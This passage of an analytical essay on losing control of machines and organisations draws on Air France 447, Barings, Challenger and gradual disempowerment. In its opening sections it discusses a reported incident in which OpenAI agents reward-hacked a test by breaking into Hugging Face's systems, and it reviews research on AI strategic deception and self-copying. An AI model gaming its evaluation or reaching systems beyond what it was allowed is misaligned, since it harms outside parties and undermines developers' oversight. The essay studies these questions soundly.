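The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess and reduce. It describes the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is close to Dennett's definition but adds that control must be reliable. As Stix and colleagues point out, the code does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. OpenAI could shut its agents down but could not reliably direct them, so the incident seems to fit the code's description.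 It does not meet the Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI regained control.

A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control still more broadly. One of its criteria is that an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions. OpenAI's agents met this criterion, but a chatbot that writes 300 words when someone asks for 200 might also meet it. The criterion presupposes only that people have given the system instructions, and it fails the test of excluding ordinary failures.

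Stix and colleagues propose three grades of loss, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The break-in at Hugging Face was probably a deviation, since the companies contained it and it seems unlikely to have caused national-scale damage. The grades can help governments decide how to prepare. How hard the harm is to interrupt depends partly on whether anyone still has a means of action, but we cannot infer from its severity which condition for control failed. Suppose two AI agents escape in the same way, and one reaches a hospital's computers while the other reaches an empty server. Their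 developers have lost the same control, although the outcomes may belong to different grades.

### The evidence for loss of control over AI

Uuk and colleagues reviewed how good the experimental evidence is for active loss of control. They looked at 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three members of the team independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result was likely to hold in the real world.

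Uuk and colleagues concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious weaknesses. They stress that this is not an estimate of likelihood. The evidence was broadest for strategic deception, with seven assessments. The evidence on situational awareness, which includes a system's knowledge about itself, was slightly against it. Two studies of self-copying disagreed, so Uuk and colleagues classed that property as speculative.

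None of the studies showed convincingly that its results would hold outside the laboratory. The artificial settings could make AI systems seem more or less dangerous than they are. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for the studies' influence, which probably favoured striking results. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, which are now out of date.

The break-in at Hugging Face provides some of the missing evidence, because nobody staged it and the agents reached another company's real systems. It shows that agents can cheat on a test in ways that harm outsiders. This is relevant to another of the eight properties, reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. But one incident cannot show how often this happens, and these agents were working with reduced safeguards. In OpenAI's later experiments, agents were over 100 times less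 likely to compromise its systems when it added the instructions and software it normally provides to customers.

Uuk and colleagues also left passive loss of control out of their review and concentrated on AI systems that seek power. Neither the car in Tempe nor the autopilot on flight 447 had any of the properties that would enable it to seek power. To know how likely people are to lose control of an AI system, we also need to know how well they observe and understand it and how quickly they can stop it.

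### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies the five accounts to the three cases:

| Account | Air France 447 | Tempe | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to bring about what one intends | The crew lost control within about two minutes of 2:10:05 | The operator lost control whenever she looked away for too long | OpenAI could not isolate the agents by 26 May, but could still stop them |
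| Responsiveness to reasons | The crew may have lost control when they did not respond to the stall warning at 2:10:51 | The car and operator stopped responding to the road whenever she looked away | The agents were not responding to OpenAI's reasons by 26 May |
| Control gap | A gap existed before take-off | A gap existed when Uber began testing | A gap opened during training, by May |
| Regulation by feedback | The crew lost observation at 2:10:05, then their model, then most of their means of action | The operator stopped observing, and the car lacked adequate braking from the start | OpenAI's model was wrong from May, but it kept its means of action |
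| Setting and achieving goals | The crew lost control of reaching Paris when they could not cope with the failure | Uber's control over safe testing fell when it cut the number of operators | OpenAI lost control of running an isolated test by 26 May |

For flight 447, the power account gives a range of times because "can" is ambiguous. A crew who wanted to lower the nose could have done so, and at first this would have worked, so on Dennett's definition they kept control of the aeroplane until it was too deep in the stall to recover, perhaps at about 2:12. Shepherd would instead count how often the crew's actual plan would have succeeded. Once they planned to keep the nose up, that plan would hardly ever have succeeded, so by this measure they lost control within the first minute. The feedback account gives the earliest time because the crew needed to know their speed before they could choose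 a suitable plan.

On the reasons account, whether the crew lost guidance control depends on why they ignored the stall warning. If they would have responded to it in most other situations, they made a terrible mistake but still had guidance control. But the BEA notes that crews in earlier incidents had often doubted the warning, and that pilots had little practice with it. The co-pilots may therefore never have been able to respond reliably to this kind of reason, in which case they didn't lose that ability during the flight.

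A control gap made the flight vulnerable. Airbus and Air France already knew that the speed probes could fail and had decided to replace them. They modified the first aeroplane on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off. But we cannot tell from the gap when the crew lost control, because it would have existed even if the probes had not iced up on that flight.

The accounts of Tempe differ because they concern different controllers. The operator had control when she was watching the road, so she could lose it. The car could never reliably handle someone crossing away from a junction, so that control was missing from the start, not lost. Uber is harder to classify. It lost some control when it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. But on Chin and colleagues' definition, it lost control over the safety of its tests only if two operators had made them reliably safe.

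The accounts differ on whether OpenAI lost control of its agents in the Hugging Face case. By Dennett's definition, it lost the ability to isolate them but not the ability to stop them. On the feedback account, the ability to stop them was less valuable because OpenAI did not know it needed to use it. On Chin and colleagues' account, OpenAI had even less control, because it wanted an isolated test and by 26 May could not reliably get one, whether or not it could end the test early.

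The control gap in this case was in the agents, which could do a great deal of damage but did not respond well enough to the reasons against it. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour in training. If OpenAI had noticed the message board in May and shut down every run that day, it would have kept control of the outcome, but the agents would still have had a control gap, which OpenAI would have had to close before testing them again.

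## Losing control of organisations

Organisations without any AI can fail as OpenAI did, when one member knows something and another has the power to act on it.

People mean different things when they say that an organisation is out of control. A chief executive may mean that staff do not carry out head office's decisions. Trade union members may mean that their union has adopted a policy most of them oppose. Citizens may mean that companies and governments no longer respond to them. These complaints concern different controllers, so one can be true while the others are false. For example, if a general ends a mutiny in the army and then seizes power, citizens have lost control of the state even though the general has regained control of the army.

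### How much of an instruction survives

The economist Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, built a model of the chief executive's complaint. He treats control as a fraction, α, which is the part of a manager's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. Each level of a firm passes on only a fraction of what it received, so the fractions multiply. With the same α at each of k steps:

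share of the top's intentions carried out at the bottom = αᵏ

If there are six steps from the chief executive down to the shop floor and each keeps 90 per cent, the share that gets through is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. If each step keeps 95 per cent, the share is about 74 per cent, and if each keeps 80, it is about 26 per cent.

In Williamson's model, control can be lost without anyone disobeying. He thought that managers would distort orders on the way down and reports on the way up even if they all wanted the same thing. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. In one, each person redrew the previous person's sketch of an owl, and after eighteen drawings it had become a recognisable cat. The chief executive also loses some detail when a level is added, because they have more to oversee and no more time.

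Williamson used the model to explain why firms do not grow without limit. Suppose each manager has five subordinates. A firm with six steps has 15,625 workers at the bottom, who do as much useful work as about 8,300 perfectly directed ones. A seventh step would multiply the workers by five but the useful work by only 4.5, so wages per unit of output would rise by about 11 per cent. If a worker with no boss is paid half the revenue from their work, workers' wages are 94 per cent of revenue in a firm with six steps and 105 per cent in one with seven, even before the firm pays its managers.

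By this measure, a founder loses control as the firm grows because they control a smaller share of the work, but they may also get much more done. The owner of a workshop gets 90 per cent of what they intend from five employees, while the head of the large firm gets 53 per cent from 15,625.

The model assumes that nothing lost as an instruction is passed down is recovered. But a chief executive who visits the factory can correct some mistakes directly. If such visits correct half of what went wrong, the share rises from 53 to 77 per cent. Some instructions are also easier to pass on accurately than others. "Sell 100 cars this month" will probably survive six retellings, whereas "treat customers fairly" may not, so a leader can have good control of results but little control of how people achieve them. We also can't tell from the percentage which part of an instruction was lost. A crew that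 carries out 53 per cent of a repair may have left out an essential step, such as putting the bolts back.

Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, adds self-interest. His theory is about bureaus, such as government departments, which are large organisations that mostly don't sell their output on a market. Some officials are "climbers", who want power, income and prestige. Some are "conservers", who want to keep what they have, and some are "zealots", who want power partly to advance a favourite policy. Officials interpret orders to suit themselves or their section, and distort the information they send to their superiors.

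According to Downs, these distortions often accumulate from level to level instead of cancelling out. Leaders may therefore get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. He concludes that nobody can control all of a large organisation's official behaviour, or even a very high percentage of it. Most leaders of large bureaus therefore never had full control.

Downs thinks leaders need several information channels, including some that bypass the middle levels, so that they can check the official reports. The extra channels look wasteful until something goes wrong. Bureaus also try to recruit people who share their goals. But an attempt to control one complex organisation tends to create another. Downs's example is the US General Accounting Office, whose staff can also distort information.

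Williamson and Downs can describe the same failure but recommend different remedies. If an order changed because people misunderstood it, the leader should write more clearly. But if a climber changed it to gain an advantage, a clearer order will only show the climber what to avoid.

### Barings

Barings, a British bank more than two hundred years old, collapsed in 1995. Administrators took charge on 26 February, after the discovery of huge trading losses at Baring Futures (Singapore), an indirect subsidiary, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The official British inquiry published its findings that July in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995).

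The losses came from Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore. His job was to make low-risk profits from small price differences between the Singaporean and Japanese exchanges. Instead, he bet on which way markets would move and put his losses in an account numbered 88888. They came to about £2 million by the end of 1992, £23 million by the end of 1993 and £208 million by the end of 1994. By 27 February 1995 they had reached £827 million. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* notes that a quarter of the losses came on a single day, and that closing all his positions brought the total to £927 million.

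Leeson, whom Barings saw as a star performer, ran both the trading desk and the back office. The back office records and settles trades and is supposed to catch traders who break the rules, so Leeson could check his own work. The Herald reported that he hid the account from London, sent false reports and made up transactions.

Williamson's model does not fit the Barings case well. It attributes loss of control to small distortions at many steps, but at Barings one man at one step did most of the damage. A fraction between 0 and 1 also can't represent a subordinate who does harm. Suppose nine traders each make £10 million as instructed and the tenth loses £827 million. Nine-tenths of the traders did what the bank intended, but the bank is £737 million worse off.

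Downs's theory fits Barings better, although Barings was not a bureau in his sense. As he predicts, the managers in London got an overly optimistic picture. Downs says that bureaus, unlike firms, can't use profitability to measure their work objectively. Barings could, but Leeson had falsified the profit figures it relied on.

Distorted reports explain only part of the failure, because some accurate information reached London. When a trader's position loses money, the exchange demands more cash, called margin. According to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, investigators for Singapore's government found that details of these demands went daily to Baring Securities, another company in the group. The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* also describes a January 1995 warning from the Singapore exchange about account 88888.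 These were the kind of extra channels that Downs recommends, and they delivered the information, but nobody used it to stop Leeson.

One reason Barings lost control of Leeson is that it was unclear who was responsible for him. None of the managers accepted that responsibility, according to Human Factors 101's account of the inquiry. The Reserve Bank of Australia summarises the inquiry's findings as failed controls and managerial confusion. In the House of Lords debate on the report (Hansard, 1995), Lord Eatwell spoke of "a total management failure". Singapore's inspectors were harsher, finding that senior executives had tried to hinder investigations into a discrepancy found by the external auditors, the South China Morning Post reported. If they were right, Leeson's deception of his superiors does not fully explain the loss of control.

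Barings could have ordered Leeson to stop trading, or given the back office to someone else, at any time. By Dennett's definition, it kept control of him until the losses were more than it could pay, in early 1995. But it had lacked a reliable way to observe his trading since 1992. Because Leeson ran both trading and the back office from early on, the usual check on a trader was absent in Singapore rather than lost. Throughout this time, Barings controlled the subsidiary in the accountants' sense, because it could direct the subsidiary and took its profits and losses.

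### Decisions that most members reject

Members can lose control of an organisation to its leaders. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that even socialist parties committed to democracy end up under the control of their officials, who know the party's business better and are hard to replace. Control passes from the members to people they can identify.

But an organisation can also do what most of its members reject even when no official has taken over. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss such cases in *Group Agency* (2011). In a simple version, three employees who own a workshop must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it if and only if the danger is serious and the device would work.

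| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cem | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on whether to buy the device, they will not buy it. If they vote on each of the two reasons and then draw the conclusion, they will buy it, even though Ben and Cem both think they should not. With a third condition, such as whether they can afford the pay cut, all three could reject a conclusion that follows from their majority votes.

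A cleverer voting rule can't remove the problem in general. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure that accepts any set of consistent opinions from the members, treats every member equally and treats every question in the same way can always give a complete and consistent set of answers. A group that wants consistent reasons for its decisions must sometimes go against most of its members on a particular question.

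Ben never had control of the decision, so he has not lost it. He had one vote in three, and he still has that vote. He could have got the outcome he wanted, but only by lying about what he believed. If he had said that the danger was not serious, the group would have rejected the device.

The three employees together have not lost control either, provided that they chose the procedure and can change it. They may have chosen it so that they could give reasons for their decisions. The case would be different if they had always voted on the conclusion and their chair, who wanted the device, switched to voting on the reasons just before this meeting. Ben and Cem would then have lost the ability to block the purchase by voting honestly. They would have lost some control to the chair, even though everyone followed the procedure at the meeting.

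Veluwenkamp and Hindriks rely on decisions like this when they say that an organisation can be an agent in its own right. But a decision that differs from the members' views isn't in itself a control gap, since the workshop may well be safer with the device.

### The night before *Challenger*

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Hot gas had badly damaged the boosters' seals on the coldest earlier launch, when the seals were at about 53 °F (12 °C), and this launch would be much colder. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, described what happened next in its 1986 report.

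George Hardy, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

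The managers who recommended the launch did so in a conference call with dozens of people. Unlike in Leeson's case, nobody hid an account or took over someone else's powers.

Jesse Moore, who headed NASA's space flight office, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, made the final decision without knowing that Thiokol had first advised against the launch. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. In Williamson's terms, Marshall passed almost none of the message on to Aldrich.

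Whether anyone broke the rules is disputed. The commission was troubled by Marshall's tendency to deal with serious problems internally instead of reporting them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for years and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, which did not require them to report a concern that the contractor had withdrawn. She traces the accident to earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged seals, engineers and managers accepted a little more damage as normal. If Vaughan is right, following the rules more strictly would not have saved *Challenger*, because the rules allowed the objection to stop at Marshall.

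Thiokol gave up control that night, but it is harder to say who lost it. Once Hardy had said that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice, the company could prevent the launch by repeating that advice. It gave up that power when it changed its recommendation. Boisjoly and Thompson never had the power to stop the launch and could only try to persuade people who did. Moore and Aldrich could have stopped it until shortly before lift-off, but like the managers at Barings, they did not know they had a reason to.

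### Losing influence over society

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that whole societies could lose control with no single event like the *Challenger* accident to mark when it happened. They say economies, cultures and states serve people's interests as well as they do partly because of votes, laws and consumer choice, and partly because these systems have always needed people to work, buy, pay taxes, fight and create things. A government that treats its citizens badly risks strikes, lost revenue and soldiers who refuse orders.

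If AI could do these things more cheaply, the need for people would shrink. If a state got 80 per cent of its revenue from wage taxes, a general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If automation cut that share to 5 per cent, the same strike would hardly matter, although every citizen would still have a vote. Citizens would have lost some of their influence without any change in the law or any decision to take it away.

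Kulveit and colleagues think the losses would reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them. AI systems that produce most news and entertainment could shape what voters want. Each firm might prefer that every firm automated less, yet still have to automate to keep up with its competitors. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone.

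Chin and colleagues note a distinction in the argument between relative and absolute disempowerment. People's share of influence could fall even as they became richer and better able to get what they want, much as a founder's share of control falls in a growing firm. Absolute disempowerment, the worse possibility, would leave people unable to command the resources they need. They compare this with Bales (2024), who separates three ways AI could disempower people: by actively exercising power over them, by undermining their ability to get desirable things, and by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. Gradual disempowerment could include the last two without the first.

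Owning shares in automated companies might protect people, who could live on the profits without working and direct the companies through shareholder votes. But most people own few shares, and owning anything depends on a state that protects property. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that a state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to enforce their property rights.

Another objection is that states already look after many people who contribute little to production, such as children and the very old. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, which suggests that institutions can keep a government responsive even when it depends less on its citizens' work. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and schools. Other oil states have fared worse, so this protection may depend on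 how strong the institutions are before the oil money arrives.

People could also use AI to defend themselves. If AI systems do what their users want, citizens could ask them to read legislation, expose lobbying and organise campaigns. This would help with problems that arise because people don't notice what is happening. It would help less with competition, since a firm's managers may understand where automation is leading and still be unable to stop without losing out to competitors.

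The argument relies mostly on history and economic reasoning, and neither shows how fast people would lose influence or at what point they could no longer regain it. Kulveit and colleagues propose developing ways to measure people's influence, as well as limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's. Their argument is a good reason to start measuring, but it is not evidence that people have already lost control of any of these systems.

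### Whether anyone can steer a society

Some sociologists would say that citizens can't lose control of the economy or the state, because nobody can control a social system. Watson and Brezovec (2025) take this view from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. They hold that outside influences can disturb a social system but not control it.

For Luhmann, social systems consist of communications rather than people, and each responds only in its own terms. The economy deals in payments, and the law in what is legal or illegal. A government that wants people to smoke less cannot put a health policy directly into the economy. It can tax cigarettes, but in the economy the tax appears only as a higher price. Shops, manufacturers and smokers then decide how to respond.

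Yet governments often get the result they want from such taxes. The World Health Organization estimates that a 10 per cent rise in price reduces tobacco consumption by about 4 per cent in rich countries. A government that wants a reduction of about 8 per cent can aim for a 20 per cent rise, check consumption a year later and adjust the tax. This is a control loop, even though the government never tells anyone to stop smoking. Similarly, a driver controls a car's speed without directing how each drop of fuel burns, even though pressing the accelerator could equally be called disturbing the engine.

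The political scientist Fritz Scharpf replied differently to Luhmann in 1989. He pointed out that governments deal with organisations and people, who can understand politics and money at the same time. A health minister can meet the head of a tobacco company, threaten a law and negotiate an agreement.

Luhmann's followers are right that a social system can change how it responds. Smokers may learn where to buy smuggled cigarettes, so that the next tax rise has less effect. Banks may move lending to companies that a new rule does not cover. A government then has less control than it expected, and may have very little. But how much control it has varies from one policy to another, so we have to look at what happens when governments intervene. We can't work it out just from the fact that all their influence is indirect.

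### Who counts as the controller

On the power account, citizens lose control when they can no longer get a response by striking, voting or refusing to buy. The account is clear for a single person or a committee that acts together, but it is harder to say what "the citizens" could do if they wanted to. Ten million people could stop a government by striking on the same day, but none of them could do it alone. If nobody can organise them, it is unclear whether they lack this power or have it and are not using it.

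Fischer and Ravizza's account applies most naturally to individuals. If we extend it to NASA, the mechanism is the procedure for passing concerns up and decisions down. That procedure became less receptive to damaged seals as the flights went on, so NASA was losing guidance control before 1986. Boisjoly, by contrast, recognised the danger and acted on it by objecting. The workshop's procedure responds to the reasons its members accept, even when most members dislike the result.

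Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that Barings had a control gap from the time Leeson could check his own trades, and that NASA had one while it flew with seals it knew were unreliable. Both gaps were latent for years. Because the gap belongs to the organisation, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would not need to decide whether the chief executive, the board or the shareholders had lost control. They would then ask which managers and regulators should have closed each gap.

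The feedback account explains Barings and *Challenger* best, since in both cases people with the power to act lacked a correct picture of what was happening. It explains little about the workshop, where all three members know how everyone voted. In a society, the account helps identify problems of delay, since voters who can replace a government every four years may be too slow to correct a change that takes two years.

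On Chin and colleagues' account, the answer depends on which entity's goals we consider. The workshop set a goal by its own procedure and can achieve it, but Ben and Cem wanted their pay rise and did not get it. Leeson's goals conflicted with those of Barings, so the bank lost control through misalignment as well as bad information.

Accounts of control disagree about machines too, but we can usually point to a driver, a crew or a developer outside the machine, whereas the people who might control an organisation are also parts of it. Leeson's managers were supposed to control him, the directors to control the managers, and the shareholders to control the directors. Leeson controlled his trades until early 1995, when his losses became too large for him to recover by trading. We could therefore say that control of Baring Futures was lost in 1992 or in 1995, depending on whose control we mean.

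## Unnoticed failures, delegated control and control nobody had

Barings' managers kept believing they controlled Leeson although they had no reliable way to check what he was doing. A driver can make the same mistake about a car. Suppose Frankfurt's driver is coasting down a hill, happy with the car's speed and ready to brake if necessary. At 10:00 the brake line splits. No warning light comes on, and the car keeps rolling as before. At 10:03 a child runs into the road. The driver presses the brake pedal, but the car doesn't slow down.

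### When the brakes fail silently

By Dennett's definition, the driver lost control of the car's speed at 10:00, because from then on he couldn't have slowed down if he had wanted to. A comparison with another driver, coasting beside him with working brakes, shows why this time is attractive. At 10:02 the two cars are moving identically and neither driver is touching the pedals, but only one of them could stop for a child. If we say that both are in control, we ignore the difference that matters most to their passengers. The later time also makes the driver's control depend on the child, because if nobody had run into the road, he would have stayed in control all the way down the hill in a car he couldn't stop.

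*Agentially Controlled Action* makes the best case for the later date. It criticises theories, such as Frankfurt's, that treat the ability to intervene in a movement as enough for control. Its main example is breathing. Most of the time, sensors in the body track the gases in the blood, and a centre in the brainstem adjusts the breathing muscles. You can take over whenever you like, perhaps to pause for effect in a speech, but that doesn't mean you control every breath. According to the article, people control a movement only when they actually intervene in it, usually through many small adjustments.

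On this view, the coasting driver controls the car's direction through small movements of the wheel, but he doesn't use the brakes to control its speed until 10:03, so the split brake line doesn't affect anything he is doing before then. More strangely, the view implies that if he was doing nothing about his speed, he had no control of it even when the brakes worked, and so couldn't have lost control of it when they failed.

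The breathing example shows that the ability to intervene isn't sufficient for control. This doesn't refute the earlier date, which requires only that the ability be necessary. Breathing is also unusual because the respiratory system already controls it. Nothing else controls the car's speed while the driver waits, because gravity has no target speed for the car.

Fischer and Ravizza's condition for controlling an outcome, as van de Poel and Sand (2023) explain it in *Responsibility beyond control*, seems to give the earlier date, although their focus on what actually happens might suggest the later one. We set aside events that could have brought about the outcome but didn't occur, and ask whether a different bodily movement would have led to a different result. The driving instructor never touches his controls, so we set his intervention aside. The brake line has already split, so we have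 to keep that fact, and pressing the pedal at 10:02 would have changed nothing.

Someone could object that the split line, like the instructor, had no effect on the car until 10:03. To answer this, Fischer and Ravizza would need a precise rule for what belongs to the actual process. Van de Poel and Sand think Fischer and Ravizza are right to require that the outcome respond to the person's action, but admit it is not yet clear exactly how to state the requirement.

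A serious loss can look small on Shepherd's measure. Suppose the driver would need to brake on 5 of 100 trips down the hill, and would stop in time on 4 of those. Without brakes, his score for getting down safely falls only from 0.99 to 0.95, but on the five trips when he needs them it falls from 0.8 to zero. If the road ended in a long climb that would stop any car, he might not need brakes, and their failure would be as harmless as losing the connection to a variable that settles by itself.

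#### Preventing harm and assigning blame

The earlier time is more useful for preventing harm. If the driver had learned at 10:01 that the brakes had failed, he could have tried the handbrake or a lower gear. By 10:03 there might not have been time for either. Van de Poel and Sand describe forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to ensure that something happens. To have this responsibility, a person must know a workable way to bring the result about and be able to monitor the process and step in so that it works in normal circumstances. The director of a bus company, for example, should hire qualified drivers and have the buses inspected, but we don't expect the director to prevent every accident in a storm. Children running into the road are a normal hazard, so the coasting driver stopped meeting these conditions at 10:00.

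Blame depends on what someone did and could have known, so the right time may be neither of those two times. If the driver had no reason to suspect the brakes, he isn't to blame for failing to stop. If he skipped a service in March that would have revealed a worn brake line, his responsibility may trace back to skipping it, as a drunk driver's traces back to drinking. *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP* argues more generally that an ability someone had earlier can satisfy the requirement that a responsible person could have done otherwise.

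The later date is more appealing if we suppose that the driver sees the child at 10:03 and, out of malice, decides not to brake. The failed brakes play no part in his decision, and he would have hit the child even if they had worked. It seems odd for him to escape blame because of a fault he never discovered, but braking couldn't have saved the child. We can blame him fully for deciding not to try to stop and still disagree about whether he is to blame for the child's injuries.

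Other kinds of responsibility require less control. According to van de Poel and Sand, we can reasonably ask someone to explain what happened if we merely suspect that they had control. The police can therefore question the driver before a mechanic has examined the car. The driver should call an ambulance even if he did nothing wrong.

The mechanic can establish when the brake line split and whether the handbrake would have stopped the car. People who accept these facts but still disagree about when the driver lost control disagree only about how to use the word "control". The earlier time is the better choice. We can say in ordinary English that he lost control at 10:00 without knowing it, and then ask separately what he is to blame for.

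### Whether delegating control loses it

People often fear that machines will take control away from them, even though they adopt the machines to control something better. Di Nucci (2020) names this paradox in *The Control Paradox*. Van de Poel and Sand quote him as writing, "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". His reason is that software controls cars and many other things better than we do.

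A person with diabetes who chooses each insulin dose herself might keep her blood sugar in a healthy range 60 per cent of the time. If she switches to a pump that measures her blood sugar and adjusts her insulin automatically, that might rise to 75 per cent. She would then have less control over each dose but more control over her blood sugar. This seems paradoxical only if we don't specify what she controls. She still has to decide whether the exchange is worth making.

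In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) argue that a lack of direct, conscious control isn't in principle a reason to fear machines. They think the harder task is working out how much people can sustainably delegate.

Delegation has a drawback, which is easiest to see in unusual situations. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that someone using a simple tool knows why it works, the rules for using it, and when an exceptional situation justifies breaking them. When people delegate basic operations to a machine, they gain efficiency but give up "exhaustive control". For example, the patient might once have taken less insulin before an unplanned run, but the pump has no information about the run unless she enters it.

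#### Taking the task back

A principal is someone who delegates a task. Suppose three principals, Rosa, Ines and Karim, have the same kind of pump, and each has blood sugar in the healthy range 75 per cent of the time.

Rosa can switch to manual control and still knows how to choose a dose, so she could return to 60 per cent. She has delegated the doses without losing control of them in Dennett's sense. The objection from breathing is stronger here than in the coasting car case, because the pump is already controlling the doses. We can accept that Rosa isn't controlling each dose while the pump runs, but she is still controlling her blood sugar, because she chose the pump, checks that it works and would step in if it didn't.

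Ines can also switch to manual control, but after ten years she has forgotten how to choose a dose. If she took over, her blood sugar might be in range only 35 per cent of the time. Like the coasting driver, she has lost a safeguard without any sign of trouble. The button still works, so she may think she is in the same position as Rosa until the pump fails. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes people who lack the necessary know-how as having partly lost control.

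Karim's pump has no manual mode, and he has no other way to get insulin. If he can still tell the pump what level to aim for, he controls his blood sugar indirectly, much as a taxi passenger controls the destination. If the manufacturer also sets the level and ignores his requests, then however good the results are, it has taken control of his blood sugar, as the landlord did with the thermostat.

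All three have the same blood sugar, so we can't tell who has control from the results so far. We would have to give the pump a new target, or switch it off under supervision and see how well the patient manages. If two people agree on what these tests would show but still disagree about whether Rosa has lost control, one probably means control of her doses and the other control of her blood sugar.

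#### Checking the work

Principals can also keep some control by checking the delegate's work. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes delegation to AI as a tension between centralised and decentralised control, and recommends that people reclaim control by reviewing at least a sample of what the AI produces. Sampling catches common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. Suppose an AI agent answers 1,000 customers and a manager reads 50 of the replies at random. If 100 replies contain mistakes, the manager will almost certainly see one. If a single reply is disastrous, the manager has only a 5 per cent chance of reading it, and the agent may already have sent it by then.

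*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that if an AI system asks people to verify its steps too often, they may start approving them without thinking. It recommends deliberately making approval a little harder. It also warns against putting experts into a chain of delegation merely to absorb liability for results they can't meaningfully control. These experts may have a button that rejects the AI's decision but, like Ines, be unable to use it well.

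*Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses "control paradox" for a different problem. Adding technical controls to an AI system may make it more complex, which can weaken people's control over it. Di Nucci's paradox mostly disappears when we say what is being controlled, whereas whether this one arises depends on the system. A fuse makes a circuit safer and adds very little complexity. An AI system that monitors another may catch its mistakes, but someone then has to understand how both of them fail.

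People's sense of control is a poor guide to how much control they have. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research by Adam and colleagues suggesting that users feel more in control when they decide to delegate a task than when the system starts the delegation. It also reports that students were surprised when an AI agent called OpenClaw wrote files or sent emails without warning. Pilots have also been surprised by cockpit automation that was working correctly. Actual control depends less on who started the delegation than on whether the user can find out what the agent is doing and stop it.

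#### Passive loss

In passive loss of control, people delegate decisions to AI systems until they can no longer oversee them. This can turn an organisation like Rosa into one like Ines or Karim.

Suppose a tax office lets an AI system choose which companies to audit. At first, 40 officials can still do the job. Six years later, the last of them retires. After another three years, the office has closed its paper archive and must process so many returns that it can't operate for a day without the system. The office delegated the choice at the start, but lost the ability to choose well after six years and the practical ability to do without the system after nine.

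The strongest objection to calling this a loss is that the system may choose better than the officials did. If the office only wants to find tax fraud, it may have more control over that goal than before. But a new government might want to concentrate on large companies, or find out why the system audits one town so often. If the office can't change the system's instructions or evaluate its answers, it has lost control over how it pursues its goals, even if it catches more fraud.

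An office can test this by having officials choose a week's audits without the system and comparing the results. If the officials do badly, the office learns that it is losing control while it still has time to train people. It learns more from this test than from checking whether its staff are officially allowed to overrule the system.

Voters also delegate decisions. *The Control Paradox* applies the same idea to politics, arguing that voters' lack of direct control may be one cause of populism and that a better understanding of delegation could help. *Controlling the desire for control* (Innerarity, 2022) develops this comparison between machines and institutions. Voters can take power back from a government through elections, though only gradually and together with others. But most voters never made national policy directly, so a politician can't give that kind of control back to them.

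### Whether people can lose control they never had

A similar objection, which Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021), is that people can't lose control of AI because they never had control of it. If so, the argument from a failed condition doesn't apply. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what people are supposed to have controlled, and how fully.

#### Yampolskiy's argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Uuk and colleagues set out the four types of control he distinguishes. We can illustrate them with a self-driving car whose passenger says "stop" on a motorway:

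- Under **explicit control**, the car follows the order literally and stops in its lane.
- Under **implicit control**, it uses common sense and stops on the hard shoulder.
- Under **intention-based control**, it works out that the passenger feels ill and drives to the next service area.
- Under **delegated control**, it doesn't wait for an order. It might already have stopped because it judged that the passenger would approve of a break.

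As Uuk and colleagues present it, the argument begins with two extremes, explicit control and fully delegated control. Explicit control can't be complete, because no system can fully obey an order such as "disobey me". It is also unsafe, because people sometimes give orders that would be disastrous if taken literally. With fully delegated control, the system acts on its own judgement, so people have lost control. Between these extremes, developers have to choose between safety and control. A system that is free to interpret orders can avoid carrying out harmful ones, but people are less able to predict its actions, and they can't reliably control actions they can't predict.

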